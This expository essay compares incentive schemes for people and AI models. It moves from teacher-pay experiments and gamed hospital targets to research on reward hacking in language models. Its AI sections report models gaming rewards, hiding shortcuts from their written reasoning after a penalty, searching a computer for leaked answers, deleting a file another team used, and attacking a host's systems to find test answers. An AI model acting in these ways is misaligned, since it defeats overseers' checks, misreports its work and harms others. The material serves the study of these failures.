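Two large experiments on teachers' pay reached different results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) followed 100 schools in Kenya, where a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, went to schools with high or improved results in the district exams. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied bonuses for improvements in mathematics and language in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The experiment assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's own results, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results, and 100 to no bonus.

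| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 4 to 8 | 1 to 5 |
| Size of reward | 21–43% of a month's salary for winners | About 3% of a year's salary on average |
| Rewarded exams, second year | +0.14 | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded tests, second year | −0.02 in English and mathematics | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teachers' attendance | No clear change | No clear change |

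The effects on test scores are in standard deviations. An increase of 0.1 moves a pupil in the middle of the distribution past about 4% of the others.

The Kenyan teachers responded mainly to the details of the prize formula. A pupil who missed the exams was given a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects, so that schools would not gain by keeping weak pupils away. A pupil who sat the exams and got average marks scored about 25 points more than an absent one. By the second year, exam participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, although the dropout rate had not fallen. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that higher participation accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in the score used to award prizes.

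The remaining third came from better marks, and at least some of that reflected exam technique. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. On the charity's own English test, pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps, than on questions with a blank to fill in. Researchers who visited unannounced found teachers present no more often than in the other schools. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but their pupils reported no increase. A year after the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the prize formula had disappeared.

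These findings do not rule out some broader learning. The estimate for the charity's tests is compatible with gains of up to about 0.1 standard deviations, and it does not differ statistically significantly from the estimate for the district exams. Glewwe and colleagues also found no sign that pupils learned less of anything. Teachers apparently added exam preparation to their ordinary teaching. The critics of test-based pay discussed by Holmström and Milgrom had feared that it would displace that teaching.

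In India, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement. In the first year, only improvement above 5 points counted, so a teacher whose class improved by 12 points would earn 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The researchers tried to prevent easy ways of raising the score. Teachers could not gain by concentrating on pupils close to a pass mark, because every pupil's gain counted. A pupil who missed the final test counted as a gain of zero in the first year and a loss of 5 points in the second. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally. Two cases of cheating still occurred in the second year, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

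Pupils in the bonus schools did better on repeated questions, new questions, and questions that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way. Their gains in science and social studies seem to have come from their progress in the rewarded subjects, mathematics and language. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that, among pupils who had made equal progress in those two subjects, those in bonus schools had no further advantage in science or social studies. Better reading probably helped pupils use their textbooks in other subjects. In Baker's terms, the measure pointed in nearly the right direction because work on the measured subjects also produced learning in the unmeasured ones.

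### Why the results differ

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why incentives could work well in Indian schools. First, teachers were doing little. A national survey had found a quarter of them absent on a given day and fewer than half teaching, so the benefit of almost any extra effort was likely to outweigh the harm from dividing effort less well among tasks. Second, good teaching and exam preparation may differ less in an education system that revolves around exams. The first reason cannot explain the contrast with Kenya, where absence was similar, at about a fifth of teachers. The second might, but neither experiment measured how much exam preparation helped general learning.

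The Kenyan formula offered an easier way to win, because teachers could raise their school's score a good deal by persuading enrolled pupils to sit the exams, whereas Indian teachers had to improve test results to earn much. The Kenyan schools also competed for a fixed number of prizes, while in India every additional point of improvement above the threshold earned more money. Kenyan teachers knew their programme was temporary, so they had less reason to invest in learning that would take years to appear. Indian teachers were told that theirs was likely, but not guaranteed, to continue.

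Rewarding whole schools might have weakened the Kenyan programme, since each teacher could rely on the others' work. In the Indian experiment, which tested this directly, pupils' scores after two years were 0.28 standard deviations higher with individual bonuses and 0.15 higher with school bonuses. School-wide rewards were probably less effective, but they still raised scores, so they cannot fully explain the Kenyan results.

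The tests may explain some of the contrast. The researchers in Kenya tested the rewarded subjects in a different format, while those in India tested other subjects. Glewwe and colleagues point out that exam technique could carry over to the Indian tests, some of which used multiple choice. But the Indian pupils gained about as much on other kinds of question in five of six comparisons. The pupils' ages may matter too, because a seven-year-old who learns to read gains access to more new material than a thirteen-year-old who could already read. Because the two programmes differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

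### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

A factory worker can know that quality matters and still neglect it to earn a bonus. Accounting researchers study another problem, *surrogation*, in which managers come to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. A software maintainer who surrogates believes that closing tickets is the same as looking after the software. She would neglect upkeep even if she were paid a flat wage, because she no longer sees what she is leaving out.

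The experiment in *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) examined surrogation, which is treating a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. Participants made decisions as managers, and those paid on several measures of a strategy surrogated less than those paid on one. A further experiment in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that people also surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy.

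In Thiele's model, a second measure corrects how agents divide their effort among tasks. If managers are prone to surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal itself, a second measure may also help them remember that neither measure is the goal, even if it adds little information about their effort.

Researchers can separate the two problems by removing the reward. A person who was only responding to pay should return to the old mix of effort, while a person who now believes in the measure should keep pursuing it. The Chinese factory workers behaved as if they were only responding to pay. Those who had the bonus before the letter showed no significant increase in defects over the baseline once the bonus was gone. However, one day is probably too short to change beliefs about a job, and a manager who has reported the same number for years might behave differently.

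### Shifted effort and false records in schools

Records of schemes in everyday use cover more people and longer periods than experiments do, but they often come from organisations that benefit from good figures. A higher score can come from better work, effort shifted from other tasks, or a false record. Researchers need information from outside the scheme to tell these apart.

Glewwe and colleagues describe several examples from American schools. In Kentucky, scores rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but much less on another test with no reward attached. This suggests that teachers had concentrated on the content of the rewarded test. In Chicago, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes with suspicious runs of identical correct answers. They estimated that 4 to 5% of elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that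 cheating increased when the stakes rose. A second test could reveal inflated scores in both places, but showing that some Chicago teachers had falsified them required examining the pattern of answers.

School districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests. The pupils wrote their own answers, and the tests were scored accurately, but the meals raised that day's scores even though the pupils had not learned any more.

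### Training centres, nursing homes and hospitals

Under a federal programme in the United States, training centres earned awards partly for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left. A centre could keep a trainee enrolled for up to 90 days after the training ended, so it could report a trainee with a job at once and wait for one without a job to find work. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that centres used this freedom to make their figures look better.

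Every such report could be true, so an audit that checked only whether the trainee had a job would find nothing wrong. But the programme's real purpose was to raise trainees' earnings, and Courty and Marschke found that timing the reports strategically harmed that purpose by taking the centres' attention away from training.

In 2002, the agency that runs Medicare began publishing some measures of the quality of American nursing homes, without attaching a bonus to them. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that care improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. Lu could track the unpublished measures because the government already collected data on aspects of care that were left out of the public ratings.

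Nursing homes assess their own residents for the published ratings, so some of the improvement in those ratings could come from more favourable record-keeping. That would not explain why unpublished aspects of care deteriorated. The deterioration is therefore better evidence that homes shifted their effort, although other changes in the industry at the same time could have contributed.

In England, the government rated hospitals and ambulance services from 2001 to 2005 largely on whether they met targets, many of them for waiting times. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Reported waits fell sharply, and at least some of the improvement was probably real, but Bevan and Hood also found cases of shifted effort and of false records.

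Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services reported suspiciously many journeys that took just under eight minutes and very few that took just over. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times. The uneven distribution was a clue that the records were false, even without a separate measurement of each journey.

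An eye hospital in Bristol could report accurate figures while patients were harmed, because it met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A senior doctor there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their vision over two years as a result. In other places, ambulances waited outside emergency departments with patients on board, because the four-hour limit on waiting began only when the patient entered. The hospital's recorded times were accurate but left out the wait in the ambulance, which could not answer other calls in the meantime.

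### What each kind of study can detect

The source of information about unrewarded work differed between these studies.

| Setting | Unrewarded work or result | How the researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | Freedom from defects | Secret inspection of every unit |
| Kenyan schools | Broader learning, attendance, homework | Separate tests, surprise visits, pupils' reports |
| Indian schools | Science and social studies | Additional tests |
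| American training centres | Trainees' later earnings | Data on earnings |
| American nursing homes | Unpublished aspects of care | Information collected by the government |
| English health services | Care outside the targets | Inspections, audits and testimony |

In the factories and schools, random assignment makes it unlikely that an unrelated change caused the results, but a short trial can still miss effects that take time to appear. A day is long enough to reveal careless packing, but it might take months for the maintainer's neglect of upkeep to slow her down. People may also respond differently once they have had time to study a scheme. The Kenyan teachers took the prizes more seriously in the second year, after they had seen somebody win them. One part of the Indian programme ran for five years, but few employers will assign pay schemes at random for that long.

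The records come from schemes that had time to change how whole organisations worked. Their main weakness is uneven coverage of what those organisations neglected. Lu could compare published and unpublished aspects of care across many nursing homes. Bevan and Hood had to rely heavily on places where an inspector had looked or a doctor had reported a problem. They could establish that serious harm occurred but not how common it was, because a hospital with no reported harm may not have been checked.

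A company could combine the strengths of both designs by introducing a ticket bonus in randomly chosen teams and having outsiders audit every team's code for several years. As long as the audits never affected anybody's pay, the maintainers would have little reason to try to please the auditors instead of closing tickets. They might still take more care if they knew they were being observed, as the journal's referees did, so the auditors should work from copies of the code.

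## Experiments on AI models trained with partial rewards

Researchers who train an AI model write its reward themselves, whereas an employer who audits every team's code still cannot be sure what the people who maintain it think will earn them a raise. The researchers can also test the model separately for whatever the reward omits, and train a second copy with one term of the reward changed.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the true objective, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate those scores, then optimised a language model against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a while and then fell.

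Those surrogates were imprecise measures of the whole objective. Developers now often add up several rewards, each covering one part of what they want, which is closer to the problem of tickets and upkeep.

### When the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two rewards at once. In one experiment, a correct answer to a maths problem earned 1 point, and an answer shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) earned another. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a small model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. When the same model was trained on the sum of the two rewards instead, it gave a wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

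A simplified model of the training explains this. Suppose a language model can either guess the answer to a problem or work it out. A guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. A worked solution is right and short 10% of the time, and right but long 81% of the time. The remaining 9% of the time, it earns no reward.

| | Chance of being right | Average reward, simple sum | Average reward if brevity counts only in right answers |
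|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Worked solution | 91% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Under the simple sum, guessing earns 0.09 more reward, although it is right far less often. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Li and colleagues prove that the model ends up always guessing, whatever mix of answers it starts with. The proof follows the average update, so it leaves out random variation between samples. In one of their calculated runs, half the answers at the start earn no reward. As those answers disappear, worked solutions first become more common, and then guesses replace the worked solutions. The true score therefore rises before it falls, much as it did for Gao and his co-authors.

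Li and colleagues blame the way the rewards are combined, since each reward measures something desirable. In Baker's terms, however, the sum is an ordinary distorted measure, because it weights brevity and correctness equally while the developer values correctness more. A developer who valued the two equally would prefer the guesses. With the numbers above, guessing is a failure only if correctness is worth at least 1.11 times as much as brevity.

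Giving brevity a lower weight delayed the collapse in the experiments but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. The simplified model may explain this. If brevity has a tenth of the weight of correctness, guessing still earns more reward on any problem where a long attempt succeeds less than one time in ten. More problems fall below that success rate for a weaker model, so it needs a lower weight.

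Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, as in the table's last column. With this method, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% under the simple sum, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. In tests on mathematics and programming with models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, the gate greatly reduced the damage. Without it, some models learned to write programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed, and others flipped the sign of their final answer to pass a check on signs.

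The developer also has to decide which reward guards the others. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to push the model towards shortcuts. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried. It might wrongly select an unimportant reward that the model already earns nearly all the time, such as one for grammatical English, because training on it would change little.

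The gate protects correctness because the developer can measure correctness. The owner of the software company could reward his coding agent for closing tickets only when the code passes an audit, but without an audit he could not use such a gate.

### A penalty on the visible sign

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning it wrote before answering. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

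During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that the penalty reduced open discussion of shortcuts by less than the 61% suggests. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies to their number, then the shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model probably also used fewer telltale words for each shortcut it mentioned.

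This is a multitask problem in which the developer wants the model to avoid shortcuts but penalises it for writing about them. At first, taking shortcuts and writing about them nearly always went together, so an engineer looking at past records would have thought the wording was a good measure of shortcut-taking. But the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the words and still get any reward the shortcut earned. Similarly, a maintainer can raise a ticket count by splitting tickets without doing more work.

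In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such mentions stayed about as frequent. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop making them. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since training that rewards successful shortcuts would tend to increase them anyway.

Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, the hired inspectors in the Chinese factories could trust what they saw because no worker's pay depended on it. A developer who leaves the reasoning out of the reward keeps a second source of information about the model's behaviour, although even at the start of this run the reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine.

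### Paying one model to help another

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests a different prediction of the theory. Holmström (1982) showed that a team member who bears the whole burden of an effort but receives only part of the benefit will put in too little effort. In the game, two agents each choose among several options with stated values. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, that agent must accept a penalty k (the query cost) and give up a reward of 0.35 for answering an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning.

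To isolate the incentive, Malenfant paired each model with a programmed partner, so that a query always led to team success and its absence always led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the tested model received a share α of it. A selfish model should therefore query when

α > 0.35 + k.

If k is 0.1, for example, it needs a share of at least 45%. The query would benefit the team at any share, because its gain of 1 exceeds its cost of 0.45.

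Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted boundary.

| Model | Queries when they lose it 0.05 | Queries when it breaks even | Queries when they gain it 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Nearly 100% |

Each of them began to query more than half the time at a share that was, on average, within 0.03 of the prediction. Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where querying reduced its own payoff, although it could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff.

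Opus 4.8 fits the theory less well than it appears to in the table. Across all cases where querying reduced its payoff, it queried 46% of the time, about three times its rate just below the boundary. So it must have queried more often in some cases where querying reduced its payoff more, which no selfish agent would do. In some of their explanations, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

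These models read the game's payoffs in a prompt, as Nuño-Ledesma's students read theirs in a laboratory, and had not been trained on them. The results therefore show how models respond to a stated contract, not what they would learn from being trained on a reward. Their behaviour also depended on the set-up. In the full game, without a programmed partner, Fable 5 queried in 56% of episodes when queries were free but in 6% at a cost of 0.15, and its team never succeeded.

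Another experiment in the same paper did optimise behaviour for a score. In an automated process, each model reviewed its own records and scores and rewrote its instructions. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the game, the option with the highest stated value had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

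The scoring had favoured this, because two agents who queried and warned each other could earn at most 0.55 each, while two who knew the pattern could also answer their own questions and earn 1. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, uses pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so agents can tell them apart only by querying. It credits a query for the difference it makes. The five models optimised this way kept querying whichever option was unsafe, though the smaller ones often failed to use the information.

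### How often models cheat

Developers of commercial models seldom publish the rewards they train with, so most evidence about these models comes from tests after training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects many of the results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including some from the evaluator METR, the software company Cursor and the research organisation Transluce. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures, which give the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

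| Tester | Model or data | What the tester counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a programming test | Attempts that included an attempt to cheat | About 80% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Transluce | Users' coding sessions | Sessions with severe misreporting or evasion of monitoring | Nearly 2% |
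| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | Runs with cheating | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | Runs with cheating | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Runs with cheating | 18.6% |

The rates from different testers are not comparable because each used its own tasks and definition of cheating. Cursor, for instance, measured cheating only among successful solutions, so a model that solves few problems honestly will have a high rate. Gray Swan's rates do allow comparisons between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. This met the surrogate goal of freeing space, which did not account for the other team.

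Rogero finds no consistent relation between capability and the frequency of cheating. In Cursor's results, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's. More capable models also generally cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's, but they generally cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. More capable models did cheat in more elaborate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test.

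Asking a model not to cheat has had little effect. In a METR test from 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating, according to several of Rogero's sources. But when the developers of one Qwen model blocked some of the commands that agents used to look up solutions, the agents tried other commands.

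In another method, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable. Anthropic had found that a model which learned to hack its rewards also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting reduced this other misbehaviour. The model still has an incentive to hack the reward, however, and later work found situations in which the other misbehaviour returned.

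A partial reward does not always produce hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, but found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open models generalized it much more readily. The same gap in a reward can therefore lead to more hacking in some models than in others.

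### Rewarding more or less of the goal

A researcher could test how much harm it does to leave part of the goal unrewarded by rewarding a larger part of it in each run and measuring the rest. None of the experiments above quite does this. Malenfant varies how much of the team's payoff a model receives. Li and colleagues vary the weight on brevity, but their combined reward always includes correctness. OpenAI and Apollo Research took a different approach in a study that Rogero describes. They gave the model o3 beliefs about what its users and its grader wanted, then set the two in conflict. The model mostly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

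Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, trained no models, but their tests could supply the missing scale. An agent receives a program with an unfixed bug and has to write a test that detects it. The visible check is whether the test runs and fails on the faulty program. Three stricter checks stay hidden from the agent:

- The test passes once the real fix is in place.
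- It gives the same result when run again.
- It still fails after an unrelated change to the program.

Of 1,255 attempts by small language models, 722 passed the visible check, and 208 of those also passed all the hidden checks. A reward based on the visible check alone would have gone to more than three times as many tests as a maintainer would want to keep. Most of the gap probably reflects poor work rather than gaming, since these agents received no reward for passing. A researcher could measure how quality changes as the reward covers more of the goal by training one copy of a model on the visible check alone and each further copy with one more hidden check added.

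Yan and colleagues also asked whether a second measure would help an evaluator who already knows the visible result and the cost of the attempt. They had other language models grade the record of each agent's work. Four graders with 4 to 14 billion parameters made no detectable improvement. One with 32 billion parameters raised the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one by about 5 percentage points. Simple counts, such as how often the agent had run its own test, provided most of the same information and took almost no computation. However, agents could easily inflate these counts if a developer began to reward them.

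### Agents without fatigue or fear of risk

In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the owner keeps the ticket rate low because the maintainer needs extra pay to accept risk and because ticket work tires her. A language model needs no compensation for a noisy reward and doesn't get tired, although noise can slow its training or mislead it. Its tasks can still compete for other limited resources. In the experiment with maths problems, correctness and brevity competed for the same 200 tokens. In Malenfant's game, the query cost is a number subtracted from a score, and it affects a model only insofar as the model's instructions or training make the score matter.

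With enough computing time, an AI coding agent could close every ticket and do all the upkeep. If it neglects upkeep, that is probably because nothing in its training encouraged the work, and lowering the reward for tickets would not free up effort for upkeep.

Weak incentives are also harder to arrange. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so halving every reward has no effect on training. In a variant without the division, halving the rewards has the same effect as taking smaller training steps. The closest equivalent to a low ticket rate is a limit on how far training may move the model from its earlier behaviour, such as the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. The earlier behaviour corresponds to the upkeep that a maintainer does unpaid. If the original model wrote tidy code, the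 limit helps preserve that habit.

AI models also keep habits from training, whereas the Chinese factory workers' carelessness seems to have ended with their bonus. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave leading models programming problems in an environment from which they could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files that store that history, and then the rest of the computer. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments where answers did leak. Some of the searching may instead have been a reasonable gamble on problems the models could not solve, since they had no way of predicting that it would fail. If Gui is right, developers who close a gap in the reward will also have to train away the behaviour that the gap produced.
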